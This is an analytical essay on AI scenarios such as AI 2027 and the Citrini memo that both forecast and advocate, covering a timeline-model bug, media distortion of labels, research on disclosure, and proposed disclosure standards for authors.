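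A team that writes one scenario at a time can easily make this mistake without noticing. It might give 40% to a race that ends badly, 40% to a successful slowdown and, some months later, 40% to a future in which progress stalls. These add up to 120%, even though each figure looks modest on its own.

Scenario writing can cause overconfidence. The AI Futures Project attributes this to the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine.

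Multiplying the chances of the steps, as with the insurance story, helps to correct this. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of only about 11%. For the story to have even odds, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

Critics can misuse the same arithmetic. The 11% applies to one route, and the outcome may be much more likely if other routes lead to it. The steps also tend to make one another more likely. A government that has already signed a treaty on AI is more likely to pay for inspectors, so a critic who estimates the chance of that funding without taking the treaty into account, and then multiplies, will get too low a figure.

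The results from Tversky and Kahneman's analysts and Tetlock's experts show a danger in detailed stories whatever the author's aim, since neither group was campaigning for anything. The danger is probably greater for advocates, who have a reason to make the story vivid and who repeat it in interviews for months, but these experiments did not test that.

### The dispute over AI 2027's dates

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027*. The model estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied briefly at the time and at length that December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They rejected most of the criticism but accepted that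 the model had several errors.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AIs can complete, measured by how long they take a person. AI 2027 put 45% weight on a curve in which each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years. Titotal objected that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AIs start with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

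The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because it expects doublings to get easier as AI becomes more capable. It also defended the infinity, arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no limit on this measure.

This makes the curve more reasonable than it first looks, but the data can't show that it is the right one. Titotal drew six curves that arguably matched the record, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never. The team liked that part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on the team's own blog.

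Another problem was a bug. The model assumes that AI already makes AI research 1.1 times as fast and will make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrive. For the halfway point, the published code used 3.06 times as fast, but Lifland had meant to use 1.87. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had slowed research down a few years earlier, which even the model's authors did not believe.

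Fixing this bug delayed the model's median, the date by which the chance of a superhuman coder reaches 50%, by nine months. Other corrections followed, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. Together they moved the median in the simpler version of the model, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

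The team had also posted a chart with a separate, simplified curve that many people mistook for the model's output. The code for the curve had its own bug. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander pointed out that newly released AIs were landing on the curve, although Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". The team apologised for the chart, but argued that the mistake had understated its case. The curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical runs did, so the same test results would have looked more impressive beside the real model.

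### Did publicity outrun the modelling?

Titotal's broader complaint was that a gripping story and rigorous-looking research had made each other more convincing than either deserved. The reply points out that the front page of *AI 2027* called the story a best guess "informed by" trends, war games and expert feedback, and described the task as impossible. That wording was accurate, but people who see a dated story beside several research supplements will naturally assume that the research produced the dates.

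It did so only in part. Kokotajlo explained that the team wrote the story and the research side by side, and mostly used the final timeline model to check whether 2027 was plausible. The team estimated that the model took about 5% as much effort as the story. Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes pointed to the length of the research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. titotal was largely right on this point.

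The date in the title raises a similar problem. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for superhuman coders was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In a comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter who is apparently Kokotajlo says it was too late by then to push the whole story back a year. According to the first footnote on the front page, the story showed roughly the authors' mode, meaning the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a smaller one, 2027 is the mode, but the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that the event will come later or never. Many people who heard only the title would not have guessed that 2027 was only the mode.

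Titotal also advised people not to base life decisions on a model this weak, and to prefer plans that work under great uncertainty. The team agreed about such plans but said they must also work if AI advances quickly. It added that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, an outside response, accepts much of the technical critique but argues that titotal is too confident about its implications. The team's argument is stronger, because someone deciding whether to start law school has to make some guess about the next ten years. But a model that mainly expresses its authors' intuitions shouldn't count as independent evidence for those intuitions.

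### Errors and motives

These errors don't show that anyone meant to mislead. The bug made the forecast more alarming, while the chart, if the team is right, made its case look weaker. A team set on frightening people by any means would be unlikely to publish medians later than the date in its own story, or to pay strangers to find mistakes. The medians are also mild evidence that the writers did not persuade themselves, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's were still later than 2027 after more than a year of work on a story set in that year.

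Wanting a particular answer can still affect which errors forecasters catch. People look harder for bugs when a result surprises them, and a median in August 2027 fitted the story the team was writing. The team hadn't run the model backwards before publication, and says it would have caught the bug by doing so. This could happen to any forecaster with firm expectations, whether or not they are promoting a cause.

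The best evidence that concern about the audience affected the work comes from Lifland. In an online discussion in June 2025, he considered adding a prominent note that the timeline forecast depended heavily on judgement. He hesitated because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the forecast as useless, even though he thought it was informative, and he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The team later added a note saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". There is no sign that Lifland's worry changed the forecast's numbers, though it did affect what readers learned about them.

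Critics of a forecast may also write to persuade. Titotal called the models "bad" in the title of the critique. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thanked titotal for detailed and careful work but objected to that title. Titotal may well have chosen the word to attract readers or to lower the scenario's standing, but the bug was real in either case.

### How persuasion can make a forecast better

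An author who hopes to persuade people again next year has a reputation to protect. In the model of the union's researcher, this means a higher λ. If she cares five times as much about accuracy, she shades her forecast by two points instead of ten. Concern for reputation limits shading most when events will soon test the forecast and the audience will notice the result. It has much less effect on a claim about 2040, or on an author whose supporters will forgive a wrong forecast if it served a good cause.

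Ambitious claims also attract people who want to prove them wrong. Almost none of the people who commented on *AI 2027* before publication looked at the write-up of the timeline model. The serious checking came after the scenario became famous, when a physicist who was annoyed by it read the code. The team had made this possible by publishing the code and offering money for corrections. If the forecast had attracted less attention, the bug in its code might have gone unnoticed for years.

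Relying on opponents to find errors after publication has drawbacks. The corrections to *AI 2027* came after nearly a million people had visited its website, and few of those visitors will have read them. Opponents also search mainly for mistakes that favour the author's side. A sceptic would have had less reason to look for an error that made superhuman coders seem further away than the authors' assumptions implied.

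Some advocates also do better by revealing everything, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show in an example about lobbying. An interest group decides what study to fund for a politician who only wants the best policy. The group's ideal policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed goal. The group does best by funding a study that reveals the whole truth if the facts count for more, and by funding no study if the goal does.

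Real industries often fund slanted studies instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may happen because the audiences are not fully rational, or because the funders can distort results afterwards. Still, the example is useful to AI campaigners, who can ask themselves whether they would drop their demand for a pause if AI proved easy to control. A group that would drop it has good reason to publish all its evidence, and much more reason than a group that would demand a pause anyway.

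### Checks an author can run

The easiest check is to write down the important probabilities before drafting the story, then estimate them again afterwards. Suppose a team gives an American–Chinese deal a 10% chance before drafting and 25% afterwards. It should be able to name the facts or arguments that account for the change. If its only reason is that it wrote a chapter in which the deal goes well, it should go back to 10%. The early estimates also make it harder for the team to adjust its forecast to persuade readers, provided somebody outside the team keeps a copy.

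A separate forecasting team gives more protection, because its members gain nothing if the policy wins support. They should receive neutral questions with clear deadlines, and they shouldn't read the story first. The AI Futures Project did part of this for *AI 2027*. It asked forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to choose their own values for the timeline model. Their combined median was 2032, several years later than the result with the authors' values, and the project published both. But it had not specifically asked them to question the model's structure, which was the part titotal criticised most.

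Neither check does much about selection, so an author can also ask an opponent of the policy to rewrite the scenario from the same starting point and evidence. The union's researcher could give her notes to someone at an insurance company. If the new version has pages about customers whose claims are paid in an hour instead of a month, she has found something she left out. She needn't adopt the insurer's story, but she should be able to explain why hers deserves more space. Titotal did something similar with *Slopworld*, a rival scenario written for the AI Futures Project's contest, but did not present it as a forecast.

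Authors can also ask whether they would have published the opposite result. Kokotajlo has said that the team would have rewritten *AI 2027* if the timeline model had convinced it that 2027 was implausible. It is less clear what the team would have done if the first run had put superhuman coders in 2045. It might have published that date with the same energy, or gone back to look for a bug. Authors who know they would have looked for a bug should also look for one when the answer is 2027, and should run the model backwards before anyone else does.

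## How readers respond to a scenario's stated purpose

Authors use labels such as "not a prediction" and "not a recommendation" to tell readers how to interpret a scenario. A label could change how likely readers think the events are, how much they trust the authors, or what they do after reading. Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on such labels with *AI 2027* or any other well-known AI scenario. The closest evidence comes from climate communication, party politics and paid advice, and readers of AI scenarios may not react in the same way.

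### Does open advocacy cost an author trust?

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed over 1,200 American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him. A co-author describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The team wrote six versions of the post, ranging from reporting a research finding to calling for a specific policy. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues.

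The exception was a post in which Wilson called for more nuclear power plants. He lost no credibility when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants, so people seem to have objected to the particular policy and not to his recommending one. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) followed this up by comparing scientists who only gave information with scientists who backed a controversial or an uncontroversial solution. Backing a solution raised credibility in some cases and lowered it in one.

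A single post by an unknown scientist is a mild test of how readers respond to advocacy. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes a commentary in which the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to take the result as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

Endorsing a political candidate can reduce readers' trust much more. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read about the endorsement, and half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary) and trust in its impartiality by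 0.63, which are large effects for one short message.

The loss of trust also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. About 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 37% of those who had not. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell too, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate.

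The damage was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had been sure that *Nature* would not endorse anyone as among those who had been sure that it had. This makes sense, because people who already expected an endorsement learned little from hearing about it. A policy campaign may therefore do more damage to an AI research group with a reputation for neutrality than to one that readers already see as campaigning.

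*AI 2040* is more like Wilson's posts than *Nature*'s editorial, since it recommends a policy, not a candidate. But the nuclear result suggests that the effect on trust depends on the policy, and an American who strongly opposes any deal with China might well trust the authors less for proposing one.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change how authors behave. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment with 147 students. Some guessed the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, who had a better look at the jar, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser earned more for a high guess, the guesser knew this.

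| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made people more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when they did not know about the conflict. But advisers had raised their advice by $4, so guesses still went up. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, because they had given fair warning, and also gave them a reason to, because they expected others to discount their advice.

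People who write AI scenarios could react similarly. A team that announces its support for a treaty on the first page may feel freer to portray the treaty as running smoothly. However, the student advisers had no reputation to protect, while a research group that exaggerates has to face its critics.

Later work is mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) accepts that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm, but argues that disclosure succeeds mainly in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, biased advisers often believe what they say. This is a serious problem for scenarios, because writers who have come to believe their own story can't tell readers how much to discount it.

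Laws that make drug companies disclose payments to doctors have also had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises research showing that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies responded by paying more to fewer doctors.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that putting biased advice next to unbiased advice helped people to discount it. For a scenario, the equivalent would be a neutral team's forecast beside the authors' own. *AI 2027* came close to this when it published FutureSearch's later forecast, though in a research supplement that few of its readers will have opened.

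Research on AI-written messages also suggests that the type of disclosure matters. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments moved opinion by almost ten percentage points, whether they were attributed to an AI, a human expert or nobody. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels only identified the author and gave readers little reason to think the message was wrong.

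A warning about persuasion can do more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views, and reading a general warning first helped some of them resist. In one of the studies, another group also learned what the chatbot was trying to achieve. "Not a prediction" is a weaker warning than either because it doesn't tell readers that anybody wants to influence them.

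### Stories that readers know are hypothetical

A reader can accept that a story is invented and still change their mind because of it. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan had people write stories with an AI about their own lives under different policies. The stories concerned either science funding or the cybersecurity of satellites. Everyone knew the events were hypothetical.

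Writing these stories made the risk feel closer than reading an ordinary short account of it did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for the relevant policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance when compared with unrelated writing. Personal stories therefore don't always win support for a policy, but labelling them as hypothetical doesn't make them harmless. *AI 2027* is less personal than these stories, so it may have less effect on each reader.

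Headlines can change beliefs about AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI threatening humanity. Others saw similar material about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The material about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

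Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the common criticism that such stories distract the public from present harms such as bias and job losses. In their second study, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result did not replicate in the larger third study. People in all groups remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

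Telling people that advanced AI will arrive soon seems to have little effect on what they want from government. In a survey experiment by Menon and Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, American adults read about the rapid development of AI. They then expected automation somewhat sooner and worried slightly more about unemployment, but their policy preferences barely changed. Predicting an early date may therefore win less support for a policy than campaigners hope. It can also greatly affect the forecasters' reputation, as happened with *AI 2027*.

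### How 2027 became a firm date

Most retellings of *AI 2027* kept the year from the title but dropped the footnote about the authors' later median forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, includes the line "2027 becomes the year everything changes" in its summary of the scenario. The summary correctly calls the original a forecast but narrates that year's events as if they had already happened.

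On 22 November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the main text of its introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". The project explained that nobody on the team knows exactly when AGI will arrive, repeated that 2027 was the most likely year and not the median, and linked to newer forecasts.

In December the AI Futures Project released a new timeline model, and several newspapers reported that its members had changed their minds. One headline in the *Guardian* read "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group says that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* wrongly implied it had once been confident about 2027. It also says that some newspapers compared its old most likely year with a new median, and presented results based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's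 view.

Kokotajlo had moved his forecast, though by less than readers of these articles might think. His median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026. Measuring the change from 2027 overstates it by a year and treats an uncertain forecast as a missed deadline. Lifland, whose settings the papers relied on, moved his median from 2031 to 2035, so it had never been close to 2027.

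The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians very prominently. It could also have foreseen the confusion, because few people know the difference between a most likely year and a median, and the year appeared in the title, the web address and every news story.

### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies have replaced office workers with AI. Those workers then spend less, so companies cut costs by buying more AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that unemployment in the memo reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its peak.

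The preface to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reproduced by OODA Loop, explicitly calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its sole intent is to model a possibility that others had neglected. Askwho Casts AI notes that the ending returns readers to February 2026 and presents the crisis as something they can still prepare for.

The next day, the S&P 500 fell 71.76 points, or about 1%, to 6,837.75, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Companies named in the memo fell much further. DoorDash fell 6.6%, American Express 7.2% and the private equity firm KKR 8.9%, according to CNN figures quoted in *More takes on Citrini* (2026).

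TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* calls the memo the primary reason for the selling. That is probably too strong for the market as a whole, because investors were also worried about tariffs and had for some time been selling companies that AI might undercut. IBM fell 13%, but The Edge Singapore links this to Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could help modernise an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the selling may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

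The share prices can't show whether investors misread the memo, because they could have believed its label and still sold. Suppose an investor thinks the events in the memo would cut DoorDash's value by 60%. If she had never considered them and now gives them an 11% chance, the shares are worth 6.6% less to her, even though she agrees with Citrini that the crisis is unlikely.

Readers also had some reason to doubt that the memo was only a thought exercise. Lichtenberg reports that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, had been warning of a white-collar recession for months. A reader who knew this could reasonably suspect that the memo was close to what van Geelen expected.

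News coverage treated the memo's label inconsistently. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the label in full. Lichtenberg calls the memo a "thought exercise", but also writes "Citrini forecasts" and "Citrini predicted". The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) stresses that the memo is not a forecast, but an AI-generated summary above the article begins a sentence with "The report predicts". Oninvest's *A new wave of soft-apocalypse and fears over duties* (2026) describes the memo as a report claiming that the AI boom could lead to 10% unemployment.

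### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have had the same trouble for much longer. RCP8.5 is one of four pathways they adopted around 2011 so that different climate models could use the same inputs. The number is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. RCP8.5 was the highest of the four, and its emissions were near the top of the range researchers had projected for a world without climate policy.

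Many scientists, journalists and officials came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". The mistake was easy to make because the other three pathways all assumed some effort to limit warming, so researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction used RCP8.5 to represent inaction. Even the 2011 paper that introduced it described it as a conservative business-as-usual case. Readers could then mistake the most extreme of the four pathways for the expected future.

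In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked colleagues, in *Nature*, to stop presenting the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. They pointed out that it would require coal use to grow roughly fivefold by the end of the century, while the world was already moving away from coal. It would lead to nearly 5°C of warming, whereas they expected about 3°C under the policies of the time. They also wanted researchers to say how likely each scenario was.

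Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1%, and that it remained the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match for future years depended on doubtful assumptions about land-use emissions. Their argument was stronger, because a pathway can fit the first 15 years well and still require an implausible amount of coal later. Other defenders argued that warming might release more carbon from soils and forests than models project, so high concentrations could follow from lower emissions. That possibility is a good reason to study an extreme case, but it doesn't justify calling that case business as usual.

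The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said in 2021 that the likelihood of such high emissions was low. The newest set of scenarios for climate models, designed by a group led by Detlef van Vuuren, leaves them out. The group thinks emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. The new scenarios have names such as High, Medium and Low, so anyone who names one also indicates where it ranks in the set.

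### What journalists and officials keep

Journalists often keep a disclaimer when it explains what kind of document they are describing. Most of the articles on the Citrini memo called it a scenario or a thought exercise at some point. Journalists drop the label more easily in headlines, summaries and their choice of verbs, because "predicts" is shorter than "imagines a future in which". This handful of articles is too small a sample to show how often journalists keep or drop the label.

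Journalists are more likely to report that a scenario makes a recommendation than that it doesn't. Axios described the main purpose of *AI 2040* correctly when it used the word "prescription", because the proposal was the newsworthy part. Journalists had no reason to report that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation", because few of them had thought it was one.

Details about probability are lost most often. Coverage of *AI 2027* omitted the difference between a most likely year and a median, and coverage of RCP8.5 omitted its position at the top of its range of scenarios. Both omissions made the story more alarming by making the future look more certain or more extreme.

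Officials can also use a label to dismiss a scenario. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the Citrini memo "science fiction", according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. The trading firm Citadel Securities instead answered the memo with current economic data, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citadel's reply is more useful, because data can show whether the first steps towards such a crisis have begun. But figures from February 2026 can't rule out a crisis in 2028, and Citrini had asked readers to prepare for one rather than expect it.

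## What scenario authors should disclose

People act on scenarios long before anyone can check them. Two people told the AI Futures Project that playing its tabletop exercise, which grew out of *AI 2027*, had led them to change careers. They couldn't wait until 2030 to see whether the exercise was realistic, so they had to rely on the people who designed it. Authors who ask for that much trust should give readers the facts they need to decide how much to trust them, including the authors' own aims.

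Scenario authors owe their readers disclosure even though it often works badly. Advisers sometimes exaggerate more after admitting a conflict of interest, and journalists leave out the labels on scenarios. A doctor who refers a patient to a clinic she owns should still tell him that she owns it. If she doesn't, she takes part of the decision away from him, even if the clinic is good.

### Open advocates and hidden ones

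In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described several roles that experts can play. An issue advocate tries to narrow a policymaker's choices, often to a single option, while an honest broker tries to widen them or at least make them clear. Pielke considers both roles legitimate but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

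A trade union that tells a story about flood victims and then demands a law is an issue advocate. An honest broker would compare that law with a limit on waiting times, a stronger ombudsman and no change at all. If the union set up a "Claims Futures Institute" to publish a neutral-looking forecast in which only its own law works, it would be a stealth advocate even if every number was right, because readers would think they had seen all the options rather than just one.

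*AI 2040* is open issue advocacy. In its introduction, the AI Futures Project writes that it wishes "to advocate for something that is actually good". *AI 2027* is harder to classify. It discloses its authors' preference for slowing down in a box at the branch point, far from the statement of purpose. Because the preference is disclosed, this isn't stealth advocacy, but people who read only the introduction would have missed it.

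Pielke doubts that a lone expert can often be an honest broker, because nobody represents every option fairly. He puts more hope in committees with varied members. Most AI scenarios come from small teams whose members already agree on a lot, so these teams will usually find it easier to be open advocates than honest brokers.

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described why advocates are tempted to hide their doubts. He said scientists have promised to tell the whole truth, with all the caveats, but they also want to make the world safer. That takes public support and therefore media coverage, and the media reward scary scenarios that mention few doubts. He said each scientist had to find the right balance "between being effective and being honest". Critics quoted this for years as a confession, and many left out his next sentence, in which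 he said he hoped that meant being both.

Schneider later advised scientists to look for short statements that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back them up with longer articles and books for anyone who wants the details. AI scenario authors have mostly managed the second part by publishing long research supplements, but they have done less well with the short statements, which are all that most readers see.

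### Values that authors can't remove

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't keep their values entirely out of their work, and his argument also applies to forecasts. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

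Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that settling on a probability is a kind of acceptance. Still, Jeffrey's advice works fairly well for a forecaster who answers a question with a number. It is much less useful to a storyteller, who has to choose what happens at each point in the story.

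Suppose two honest authors are writing about a treaty. They agree about the evidence, and both think there is a 70% chance that the inspectors' equipment will be ready in time. The first author thinks that falsely reassuring readers would do nine times as much harm as falsely alarming them. If p is the chance that the equipment is ready, writing that it works has an expected harm of 9(1 − p), and writing that it fails has an expected harm of p. She will write that it works only if p is above 90%, so in her story it fails. The second author thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so he will write that it works if p is above 50%, and in his story it does.

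Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, accepts that values can help decide how much evidence is enough. But she says they must not take the place of evidence, as they would if an author made the equipment work because he wanted the treaty. Readers can't tell from the story which of these an author has done. Authors can help by saying which way they leaned when they were unsure, for example, "Where we were in doubt, we chose the more dangerous outcome." Readers who weigh the mistakes differently can then adjust for that.

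### Can openness do harm?

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, argued in 2018 that science communicators have no general duty to be open or transparent. Many people have a false picture of science, in which researchers have no values and seldom disagree. If these people see how good research works, they may wrongly conclude that it is bad. In 2009, for example, hackers took emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Several inquiries found no fraud, but the rivalry and impatience in the emails gave people a reason to doubt findings that deserved their trust.

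Eli Lifland had a similar worry when he hesitated to tell readers how much the *AI 2027* timelines relied on judgement. The worry is reasonable, and John is right that more disclosure isn't always better. If a team published every draft and chat message, readers would have too much to read and opponents could quote the embarrassing parts.

But John's argument works best where people already have good grounds for trust. Thousands of climate scientists check one another's work, so the public can sensibly rely on the field without knowing how it operates. A scenario written by six people has no comparable system of checks. If readers trust it too much, hiding its weak points only keeps them from correcting that mistake.

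Concealment also works only until someone discovers it. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. It would have been better for readers to learn of those ties from the panel, whatever effect they had on its work.

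John's objection narrows the duty to disclose, but authors should still disclose anything that would change how a sensible reader uses the scenario. This includes their financial interests and their weakest assumption, but they don't need to disclose their emails.

### Rules for intelligence analysts, think tanks and climate scientists

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysts in American intelligence agencies. It grew out of the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to the National Intelligence University, expressed confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and the directive followed in 2007.

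The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets out the current standards for US intelligence analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must separate information from assumptions and judgements. When an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also consider alternatives, name signs that would change their minds, and say how a judgement differs from earlier ones.

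Most of this would improve a scenario, but the directive's scale of probability words is too coarse. It defines "unlikely" as 20–45%. Lifland estimates that America has a 25% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it races and a 40% chance if it spends its lead on safety. Avoiding a takeover would count as "unlikely" under either plan, which hides a 15-point difference that matters a great deal when choosing between them.

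The directive also forbids analysis "shaped for" advocacy. That suits an agency that leaves policy to others, but it gives no guidance to authors who want to recommend something openly. The directive doesn't cover analysts' finances, which government ethics rules deal with separately. Independent scenario authors have no equivalent rules. The directive does let analysts who think politics has distorted a judgement complain in confidence to an independent ombuds. A scenario team could easily copy this by naming an outsider to do the same job.

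RAND's practice is closer to what scenario authors need. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, state near the front that they endorse no particular forecast or scenario. They explain that their centre at RAND started the project itself, paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and lists all its donors online. They also disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, with people directing, checking and revising it. That disclosure is useful because those companies have a large interest in what policymakers believe about AI.

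RAND tells readers that it requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest and that donors don't influence its findings. Readers can't tell from the report whether an author owns shares in an AI company, so they have to trust RAND's screening. It is easier to trust a large institution to do this than a new group of six people. Even donors who never interfere can choose to fund people whose views they already like.

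The IPCC (2024) considers an author to have a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from a report's contents, and a bias if they merely hold a strong view. The panel manages bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another. Authors declare their interests before they start and update the declaration every year. An author with a conflict can sell the investment that creates it or withdraw from the relevant discussion.

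The distinction is a good one, but small scenario teams rarely recruit people who disagree with them, so they need to disclose their views as well as their financial interests. The IPCC also keeps the declarations confidential and later destroys them. It discloses a conflict publicly only when it makes an exception for an author whose contribution is unique. Its policy covers only current interests, so a pending job application counts but the possibility of applying one day does not. Interests other than shares and jobs also matter. Thorstensen's *Patent-holders on expert committees* examines patent-holders on IPCC writing teams and argues that they increase the risk of bias.

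### A standard for scenarios

Nobody designed these rules for people who forecast and campaign in the same document. A standard for them would have ten items.

Purpose is the most important thing to disclose. Authors should state their main aim and any secondary one, such as "to forecast, and to persuade governments to slow down". Some readers will discount the scenario as a result. That hurts authors who have been scrupulous, but readers are entitled to take the aim into account.

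Authors should also show which parts are forecasts, which are assumptions and which are recommendations. Readers need to know this before they can score a forecast or reject a recommendation. The general rule in *AI 2040* left it unclear whether the phone call between the American and Chinese presidents was a prediction or a hope. A mark in the margin would have made this clear. Such marks interrupt the story a little, so authors could limit them to passages that readers might misread.

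Each branch needs a probability, or readers may assume the endings are equally likely. A single number can seem more precise than it is, and co-authors may disagree, so a range is often best. Authors who think any number would be meaningless should say so. The Government Office for Science, for example, tells readers that likelihoods are outside the scope of its report.

Key assumptions are the ones that would alter the ending or the recommendation if they changed. An author should list perhaps five, because the important ones are hard to find in a list of 40. For *AI 2040*, the list would start with the assumption that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without a deal. Listing key assumptions makes a scenario easier to criticize, but it also directs the criticism to where it is most useful.

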